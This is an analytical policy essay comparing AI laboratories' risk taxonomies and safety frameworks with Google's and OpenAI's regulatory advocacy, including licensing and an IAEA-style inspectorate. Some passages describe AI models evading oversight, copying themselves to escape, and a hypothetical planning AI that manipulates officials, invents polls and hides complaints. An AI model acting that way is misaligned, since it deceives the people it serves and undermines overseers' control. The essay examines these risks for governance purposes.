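The evidence for continuity is fairly good. Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology. In one study that the paper cites, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation that went into the model. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but the paper reports only a few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and the two it describes followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computation. One complication the paper mentions is that users might discover a technique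 that sharply improves a model already on the market, giving it abilities that nobody has tested.

Much of the paper's plan depends on AI progress being continuous. On that basis, its authors expect to see the new risks of superintelligence coming, so they leave them to later work. That is a large omission for a company whose leader signed a warning about extinction.

If AI capabilities jumped suddenly instead of improving continuously, the transparency laws would lose much of their value. Under laws like SB 53, regulators use reports on today's model to judge what to expect from the next. After a sudden jump, the previous model's clean record would be weak evidence that the new one was safe. A dangerous system could exist inside a company before anyone had written a test for it, so rules would have to apply before training. A licensing agency might not help much, because its staff would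 know no better than the developer what to test for. A limit on the size of training runs might be the better policy. Shah and colleagues write that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins, and that in the extreme case adequate protection becomes economically infeasible. A government that believed it was in the extreme case would have to stop large training runs or accept the risk.

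Acceleration would cause problems for some rules even if continuity held. If AI research sped up tenfold, a yearly audit like the one in Illinois would have to cover ten years of progress at the old pace. Duties tied to a model's measured abilities would work better than those tied to a fixed schedule.

### Why the paper sets two categories aside

Of the four areas, Shah and colleagues make plans for only misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering works well when nobody is trying to cause harm. It has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and defences against deliberate attack should catch accidents too. They think a mistake might still be disastrous if an AI system doing research invented something dangerous without recognising the danger, or if armed forces under competitive pressure gave AI too much responsibility too soon.

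The argument about safety engineering works only if AI companies practise it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, finds that emerging safety practices in frontier AI often depart from established risk management frameworks and may even undermine them. Shah and colleagues' main remedy for mistakes is more capable AI, which should reduce errors but also increases what an attacker or a misaligned system could do. The military case is a matter for governments, since no AI company could settle whether humans keep control of nuclear weapons. Shah and colleagues suggest banning AI from situations with extreme stakes, and note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed the need for human control over these weapons.

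Google DeepMind excludes structural risks for different reasons. It says that each one usually needs its own response, and that they are harder for a developer to address because they "often require new norms or institutions". For example, people might gradually lose control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, or AI surveillance might make dictatorships more stable.

This is a reasonable way to limit a technical paper, and the authors call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. But how hard a problem is for AI developers to address doesn't indicate how large it is. If the authors are right that new institutions are necessary, then somebody outside the laboratories has to build them, which is a conclusion about policy. They do not propose any such institutions. A company that accepted their conclusion would have a strong reason to ask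 governments for them, though the Google staff who write to governments did not write the paper.

A company can also do more about structural risks than their exclusion suggests. It can't end a race alone, but it can publicly support a rule that would bind both it and its competitors.

This exclusion is also in some tension with the assumption about acceleration. Structural risks supposedly develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to respond, yet Shah and colleagues think AI progress may soon leave people very little time to react to anything. New institutions take years to set up, so anyone who takes acceleration seriously should want to start on them early.

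### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind implements its plan for addressing misuse through the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for when a model needs extra protection. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities a model would need for each. It calls these thresholds critical capability levels, and each one corresponds to a specific threat.

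That list has changed several times. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises the original May 2024 domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. In February 2025 Google DeepMind reorganised the framework under two headings, misuse and deceptive alignment. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the approach to misalignment as exploratory.

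Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, merges misalignment with automated AI research and adds a lower kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the tracked level for misalignment if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then assesses the risk periodically. The thresholds for severe harm in this domain all concern AI research, such as the ability to replace any team at Google that works on improving AI. So a model that was excellent at deception but mediocre at research would reach only the lower level, where Google DeepMind does not require a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable).

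The recommended security levels suggest how the company ranks its fears. They follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher numbers mean stronger protection against theft. Models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation need level 2 plus some additions. A model that substantially speeds up AI research needs level 3, and one that can automate it needs level 4. The company reasons that a thief with enough computing power could use an automated researcher to quickly develop abilities far beyond the other thresholds.

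Manipulation has been in the framework since version 3.0. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes that version's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Version 3.1 keeps manipulation under misuse and still describes its threshold as exploratory. This leaves out a case that Shah and colleagues describe in their paper. An AI system helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout, so it persuades the planners, invents polls that show public support and hides the complaints. No user has asked it to manipulate anyone, so they class this as misalignment. The framework would cover such a model only if it crossed the threshold for evading oversight, which is a different skill from persuading people.

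Structural risk appears in version 3.1 of the framework only as something that automated AI research could make worse. But one of the framework's rules shows how a race could work in practice. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model with dangerous abilities, it may consider that competitors already offer similar abilities with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. That argument is fair for any single release, but if every company used it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind says in the same document that its protections will be effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones, which is an argument for a common rule.

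### How the other companies divide risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have shorter lists, mostly organised by subject. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* named four catastrophic risks that Anthropic wants the law to address: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic chose them because it considers them severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

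OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, none of which is misalignment: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observes that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework still guides the company's decisions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model.

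xAI uses the broadest headings. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sums up the model's dangers as malicious use and loss of control, and rates both as low.

| List | Risk areas | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Harm that the developer intends; any plan for mistakes or structural risks |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation); AI research and misalignment | Mistakes; structural risks, unless AI research worsens them |
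| Anthropic, June 2026 | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research | Chemical and nuclear weapons; manipulation; mistakes; most structural risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Nuclear weapons; manipulation; misalignment as its own area; mistakes; most structural risks |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Mistakes; most structural risks; AI research as its own area |

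Lists organized by subject have one advantage over DeepMind's four categories, because their headings don't specify whose intent counts. "Biological weapons", for example, covers a developer who makes such a weapon as well as a customer who does. But none of the lists has a heading for a company that uses AI to take power.

The term "loss of control" needs particular care in a law. Shah and colleagues avoid it as a category because it covers three dangers that need different defences. A person might deliberately set an AI system loose (misuse), the system might escape by itself (misalignment), or people might hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back (structural risk). SB 53 covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. It would not cover gradual handover, because people would be giving up control without the model evading it.

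OpenAI's criteria help explain why structural risks get so little attention. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Those are sensible rules for deciding what to test in a model, but no test of a single model could measure a race between companies, even though such a race may well be plausible, severe and irreversible.

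## Google's policy advocacy compared with its laboratory's risk taxonomy

On 13 March 2025, a few weeks before Google DeepMind published its four categories of risk, Google's policy staff answered the White House's request for comments. In *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. About one of the twelve pages deals with the dangers of the most capable models. The document mentions artificial general intelligence once, as a reason for federal work on American leadership and national security, and doesn't mention misalignment or loss of control.

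### The March 2025 submission

Google asked the administration to support a federal law that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development". It wanted a single national framework focused on national security instead. Preemption alone addresses none of the four risk categories in the laboratory's taxonomy, because it removes rules without adding any. There were also few state rules to remove at the time, since California's Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and would not sign SB 53 for another six months. Preemption would mainly have blocked laws that states might pass later.

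Google mostly wanted voluntary measures from the federal government. It asked for the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for major AI risks, write security guidelines and help a private testing industry grow. Google thought the government's expertise was most useful on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These requests address misuse. Google didn't ask for tests for misalignment, although the same programme could have included them.

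The proposal for "home government" testing is the closest the submission comes to a new international institution. A developer would work with its own government to test for abilities that matter for national security, and other countries would accept the results. This proposal too is aimed at misuse, and it would spare Google from repeating the tests in every market. It could also create a structural risk, since a government that wants to promote its AI exports has a reason to be lenient with its own companies. Google asked for global agreement on risk thresholds, which would help with that problem if countries enforced the agreement. But Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models.

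Google supported the goal of **export controls** but disputed the method. It objected to the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to limit chip exports to most of the world. Google said that such rules put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which it is one of the largest. It also asked for more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security and better tools against smuggling. Those requests address misuse, by making it harder for hostile states to get chips. The relief for cloud providers addresses no category in the laboratory's taxonomy. It is also hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's fear of what a thief with enough computing power could do with an automated researcher, since that fear should make the company care a great deal about who can rent computing power.

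Google's **liability** request directly concerns misuse. Google sensibly proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step, but added that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. However, developers largely control the defences against misuse that Shah and colleagues recommend. By Google's own principle, a developer that was careless in training its model to refuse dangerous requests should be held responsible for that carelessness, even if the person who misused the model is responsible for the crime.

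Google opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. The first two objections are commercial, and the third is a fair concern about misuse. All three are arguments for letting companies redact sensitive passages, as Illinois later did with its audit reports, but not for telling the public less about how a company manages risk. Google preferred to rely on model cards (short documents describing a model and its tests), which it said were already an industry norm.

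Google wanted to keep the copyright exceptions that let companies train models on publicly available protected material without negotiating with its owners. This position is unrelated to the four categories, as are its requests on electricity supply, patents and skilled immigration. Its suggestion that the government act against "anticompetitive licensing" when it buys cloud services is also unrelated. That change would help a cloud company trying to win customers from an incumbent.

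Google and its laboratory do agree about mistakes. In its submission, Google recommends regulating particular uses of AI through existing sector rules, because AI poses different risks in autocorrect than in an emergency room. Shah and colleagues likewise leave most mistakes to ordinary safety engineering.

### The European code of practice

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the EU's code for general-purpose models. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company warned that the code and the AI Act risked slowing Europe's development of AI. Kroet (2025) identifies the author as Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs. Walker was particularly concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Two of these concerns also appear in the March submission, and none of the three is a claim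 that the code's safety duties target the wrong dangers.

Even so, Google signed the code without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google therefore accepted duties concerning misalignment in Europe that it had not proposed in Washington. It gave up little by signing, because the Act would have bound it anyway and signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate. But a large company could refuse to sign, as Meta did.

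The code may also have influenced the laboratory. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September, two months after the code listed it. If the code prompted the addition, the law shaped the company's threat model, the reverse of what one would expect.

### Hassabis and Legg in their own names

By the summer of 2026 Hassabis was asking for much more than Google had. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published on 18 June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for regulation quick enough to keep up. On 14 July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that companies and countries were locked in an intense race and that progress was outpacing understanding. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems given enough time, but thought they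 were not giving themselves that time.

This is a structural risk in Shah and colleagues' sense, and Hassabis proposed a new institution to deal with it. The United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the money. The plan has several stages:

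1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that passes certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Developers voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for cyber and biological dangers, for deception and for attempts to get around safety guardrails.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the US market.
5. If the danger is serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the frontier developers.

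The fourth stage amounts to licensing, if the body's federal overseers count as government. It doesn't strictly contradict Google's earlier opposition to checkpoints on *development*, because the check would come at release. But a check at release could come too late for the self-improving AI systems Hassabis warned of, which could be dangerous inside the company that built them long before anyone proposed to sell them. Kahn (2026) makes the related point in *A FINRA for AI?* that governments could build military models without needing access to the American market.

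The thresholds are also a problem because Hassabis wants them updated as AI improves and would exempt every model below the frontier. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. If the thresholds rise with the frontier, some of those models will be exempt by the time they appear. A threshold fixed to a dangerous ability would address the risk he describes better than one that moves with the state of the art.

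FINRA's record is not very reassuring. Kahn cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none, while SLCG found at least 13 that deserved it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory ones. Hassabis had not provided that roadmap or specified who would order a slowdown, or on what evidence.

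Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, signed the 2023 extinction statement and was one of Shah's co-authors on the April 2025 paper. Neither document contains a request to any government for an international body or a slowdown.

### What Google has adopted

Hassabis published the essay in his own newsletter, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto". But he signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind and had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials. He gave up that post on 5 August (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026) and became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026).

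For a while, the federal government looked likely to adopt the idea. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a proposal for such a body under the SEC. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the draft executive order then stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected in public. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

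OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undefined (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

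Without government involvement, the plan loses the parts that mattered most for structural risk. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, but an AI company could decline to join the new authority. A private body would also struggle to coordinate a slowdown, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, and federal supervision is one of the few things that might protect them.

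Google also made a commitment to the government when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which covers internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). In October Hassabis again spoke in general terms, saying that governments must balance regulation against opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

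These steps neither turn Hassabis's plan into a formal request from Google for legislation nor commit the company to a position on the federal bills now in draft. One bill, from June 2026, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another, in the Senate, could let regulators block a model before release. *Senate's Proposed AI Kill Switch Could Give Washington Veto Power* (Ehsan, 2026) discusses that power alongside Alphabet's $460 billion in unfilled cloud orders.

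Google has been more active in the states. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported in September that Google was pushing for loopholes in those laws and that technology companies wanted wording to exempt some of their key products. Chatbot laws mostly concern harms to individual users, which fall below Google DeepMind's threshold of severe harm, so Google's position on them reveals little about how it would treat a law on catastrophes.

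| Category | Google to the White House, March 2025 | EU code, signed July 2025 | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Voluntary federal tests; no developer liability for users' misuse | Duty to assess weapons, cyber and manipulation risks | Tests before release, later compulsory |
| Misalignment | No request | Duty to assess loss of control | Tests for deception and evasion of guardrails |
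| Mistakes | Existing sector rules | Incident reporting | No specific proposal |
| Structural risks | Shared standards among allied countries | Common duties for signatories | New standards body; coordinated slowdown |

### Does the taxonomy guide the policy?

Shah and colleagues wrote that addressing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions. In March 2025, Google asked for a few new norms and hardly any new institutions. Either Google did not base its policy on its laboratory's risk categories, or it believed that existing bodies were enough.

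The second possibility is plausible for misuse, since NIST and the national laboratories have relevant expertise and Google asked the government to use it. It is much less plausible for a race between companies, because a company can skip a voluntary test if a competitor has, and none of the bodies Google named had the power to make both of them take it. Google might have changed its mind as models improved, but its 2025 submission contains no argument that existing bodies could manage a race. The better explanation is that the risk categories had little influence on what Google requested.

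There may be innocent reasons for the omission. The paper is a technical work, not a policy platform, and it came out after the submission. The White House had also asked about American dominance in AI, which gave Google little reason to discuss catastrophes. But Google also argued against checkpoints on development and against broad disclosure, both of which could be useful against the risks that its laboratory had decided to leave to others.

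A single federal standard might be safer than fifty state ones, as Google could argue, since engineers who fill in several versions of the same report have less time for testing. Whether it is safer depends on what replaces the state laws. To use invented figures, a state law that would remove 10% of some risk if it worked, and has a 60% chance of working, removes 6% on average. A binding federal rule that would remove 30% and has a 50% chance of working removes 15%, so replacing the state law with it would reduce the risk further. A voluntary federal scheme might be easier to set up and have an 80% chance of working, but if it would remove only 5% of the risk because the most careless companies stay out, it removes 4% on average, less than the state law. In March 2025, Google described something much closer to the voluntary scheme.

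Google also has many policy interests besides protection from catastrophe, because it sells advertising and cloud computing and trains its models on enormous quantities of other people's writing. Those interests explain the eleven pages on other subjects, but not the content of the twelfth.

The 2025 submission provides almost no evidence of Google's motives, because most of its requests would save Google money or trouble. An opportunistic company would have made the same requests, and so would a company that was committed to safety but thought state laws were clumsy. Google's signing of the EU code is slightly better evidence of commitment, since Meta refused to sign it.

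Hassabis's plan is harder to judge. Google would have to wait up to a month before each major release and pay a share of the body's budget. Because the plan exempts companies below the frontier, it also avoids the usual complaint that big firms want rules to crush small ones. But Google would gain from parts of it. Kahn notes that in July Google had delayed its flagship Gemini model because of weak results on coding tests, and a company that is behind may welcome a slowdown that applies to everyone. Developers of open models at the frontier would face an extra burden, since they can't recall a model after release if the testers missed something.

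The timing doesn't show whether safety concerns or commercial interests drove the position, because the risks and the commercial incentives changed together. In June 2026 the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". Anyone worried about those models would want a better system for checking them, and so would any company that feared its own product might be frozen next.

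Google could act on the plan without waiting for a law or a new authority by giving CAISI each frontier model 30 days before release, starting with the next one. It could also ask Congress, in its own name, to make that review mandatory for all developers.

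## Licensing and an international inspectorate: OpenAI's proposals of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI proposed stricter oversight than the standards body Hassabis would propose three years later. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Six days later he and two colleagues called for an international authority that could inspect the projects building them. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous".

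### The Senate testimony

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness at the 2023 hearing for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The first was an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. The second was a set of safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. The third was a requirement for audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

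Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define what it covers. Altman replied that an amount of computation would be the easiest threshold to set, though the figure would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, which is harder to write, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

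In his milder written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote only that the government "should consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. A developer can register a model without waiting for permission, so a simple register could have satisfied this request but not his spoken one.

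Neither version included much of a threat model. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs. Gary Marcus, a professor testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways. His suggested tests are more informative, since they cover both loss of control (a model that copies itself and escapes) and misuse (a model that helps design a pathogen).

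### "Governance of superintelligence"

Altman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. They gave this cautious timeline but did not explain how such a system would harm anyone.

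They argued that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". Shah and colleagues later argued similarly that society must prevent even the first severe harm. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it supports a ban at least as well as it supports licensing.

One of the post's three proposals is coordination among the leading projects. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The yearly limit resembles the capability ceilings that OpenAI discussed in November 2026.

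Another proposal was "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computation. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set levels of security. Altman and his co-authors hoped that tracking computation and energy use would make this workable. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

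The remaining proposal is technical work on making a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question.

All of this would apply only to models above "a significant capability threshold". Companies and open-source projects could develop models below it without licences or audits. The three authors thought the risks of 2023's systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

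They also did not propose stopping development, because they thought the potential benefits were enormous, the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, and the number of people building it was rising rapidly. They said that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. But an inspectorate that must find every project above a threshold needs much of the same surveillance. The best reply is probably that a developer who can get a licence has less reason to hide than one who faces a ban, though this applies only to developers who expect to pass the tests, and not to an army that has no intention of showing its best system to foreigners.

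### What the IAEA does

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Each of these states declares its nuclear material and facilities. The agency must then verify that the declaration is correct and complete, according to UNIDIR (2020), a United Nations disarmament research institute. Checking correctness is mostly bookkeeping. Inspectors count and measure fuel assemblies and containers of powder, then compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. Seals and remote monitoring cover the time between visits. The unit of account is the "significant quantity",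 which is roughly enough material to make a bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium.

The IAEA's safeguards work is surprisingly cheap. In 2014 the agency carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks and applied more than 23,000 seals, on a regular safeguards budget of €131 million (IAEA 2015).

Checking completeness is harder, because inspectors have to look for things that nobody has declared. The agency began to strengthen its methods after it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 and found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993, according to a timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because a particle too small to see can show how far someone has enriched uranium, as Georgia Tech explains.

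If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director-general, who must tell the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board agrees there was a breach, it must report the state to the UN Security Council, under the statute quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance by 2022.

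Inspectors can expose a violation, but ending it depends on powerful states that may disagree. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council, with two of the veto holders, Russia and China, against (Al-Monitor, 2026). Inspectors had been shut out of key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026).

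The authority OpenAI proposed would have needed powers that the IAEA lacks. The IAEA does not license reactors, which national regulators do, or decide how widely a country may use nuclear power. Its safeguards apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. It has no mandate to inspect American or Chinese warheads, whereas an authority for superintelligence would have to start with American and Chinese laboratories. This is a more basic problem than any technical difference between uranium and software.

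### Uranium, chips and copies

Nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both very hard to make. Inspectors can weigh these materials, and any that goes missing leaves a gap in the accounts. Uranium's enrichment level is also a strong indication of its purpose, since power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to under 5% and weapons typically use about 90%.

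| | Hard to obtain? | Countable? | Does diversion leave a gap? | Does its form reveal its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | Yes, by weight | Yes | Largely |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Only if someone removes them | No |
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model weights | Hard to train, easy to copy | No | No | Only after testing |
| Algorithms | Hard to discover, easy to copy | No | No | Rarely |

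Chips are the best match. Altman told the Senate that international standards were more practical than they sounded because of the chip supply chain and American power over the companies in it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) broadly supports him on how concentrated the supply chain is, reporting that the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan design and produce over 90% of specialised chips. But China is one of them, so no single country could cut off everyone else.

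Counting chips also doesn't show what they are computing. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could reach the 10^26 threshold of the American state laws in about 12 days, using about 3% of its yearly capacity. To detect such a diversion of capacity, the authority would need reliable records of what the chips had computed, accurate to within a few per cent, from companies that regard such records as trade secrets.

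Energy use has the same weakness. It can reveal a large data centre, but one used to train a dangerous model may draw about as much power as one used to answer customers' questions.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are even harder to track. Copying them leaves the originals in place, so a theft doesn't create the shortfall in inventory that stolen plutonium would. A thief also needs far less computing power to run the copy than the owner needed to train the original, so controls on chips would offer less protection after a theft. For these reasons, OpenAI was right to propose that its authority have a say over security.

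Improvements in algorithms undermine a threshold based on computation. Physics limits how little plutonium can make a bomb, but nobody knows the least computation that could produce a dangerous model. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years. If the threshold stays the same, dangerous models will appear below it. If the authority lowers it, it will have to inspect more developers, including some of the small ones that OpenAI wanted to exempt. A threshold based on ability avoids this difficulty, but inspectors would often have to test a model to determine whether it falls under their authority.

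Carnegie reached a similar judgement about the analogy, although it thought the IAEA's overall record impressive. It noted that nuclear weapons require a narrow set of materials and large programmes that even governments struggle to hide, while most of what goes into AI spreads easily. Private companies lead AI development and have little reason to slow down. Carnegie also wrote that the existential danger from AI was still theoretical, with no equivalent of the mutual fear that pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into arms control. This last objection has weakened as models have improved, but rival states would still have to share that fear before they agreed to a treaty.

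Carnegie expected a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, with no one in charge, rather than a single agency. Different groups of countries would share scientific findings, set standards, spread the benefits and manage security risks. This is more realistic and suits problems that countries can reduce piece by piece, but it is a poor substitute for what OpenAI wanted. If one unsupervised project could cause a catastrophe, supervising most projects leaves much of the danger in place. Carnegie itself warned that dissatisfied countries could seek a friendlier forum or create their own.

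### The scenario the argument needs

Put together, the testimony and the post contain an argument with seven premises:

1. Within about a decade, somebody may build a superintelligence that could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The first such catastrophe could be the last, so the rules must come before it.
3. The danger comes from systems above some threshold, and weaker systems can wait for ordinary regulation.
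4. Only a few projects can reach the threshold, and outsiders can find them by their computation and energy use.
5. Inspectors can recognise a dangerous system in time and stop it.
6. The governments that matter, including those of the United States and China, will let them in.
7. The cost is acceptable, because the rules leave everyone else alone.

The argument fits a world in which a few very large, visible projects pose nearly all the danger. That was a fair description of the frontier in 2023, when Altman told Senator Cory Booker that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw a safety benefit in this because the public would have fewer companies to watch.

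OpenAI's own reason for not stopping AI counts against the fourth premise. If the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of builders rises rapidly, it will not remain limited to a few large projects. An inspectorate might still be useful for several years, which could be enough if researchers solved the safety problem in that time. OpenAI does not make this argument in the post, though it would have been a better one.

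The fifth premise depends on the technical work. An inspector can check whether a model copies itself in a test, but nobody in 2023 knew how to certify that a system smarter than its examiners was safe. A careful authority might have had to refuse every application, which would amount to the ban that OpenAI had called too difficult. If the authority approved systems it did not understand, the licence would mainly give the public false confidence. At the hearing, Blumenthal warned of a more ordinary version of this problem, that companies would "run circles" around an agency without enough scientific expertise.

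One clear strength of the scheme over Hassabis's later plan is that the authority could act before a company wanted to sell its model. The scheme covers *efforts*, and Altman's written testimony covers development as well as release.

The proposal does much less about a terrorist with a model just below the threshold, or about open models that match earlier frontier models at a fraction of the cost. It has nothing specific on the gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems that each pass their tests, and it doesn't explain who would restrain the licence holders. Three licensed superintelligence projects would be easier to inspect than thirty, but would also put a great deal of power in the hands of three organisations. Altman and his co-authors wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems but wrote that they did not yet know how to design it.

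### The commercial reading and the EU AI Act

The commercial interpretation follows Stigler's argument that licensing keeps out competitors. In May 2023 OpenAI had the world's best-known chatbot and a newly released model, GPT-4, that few companies could match. Marcus warned the senators, in Altman's presence, about regulatory capture through rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it".

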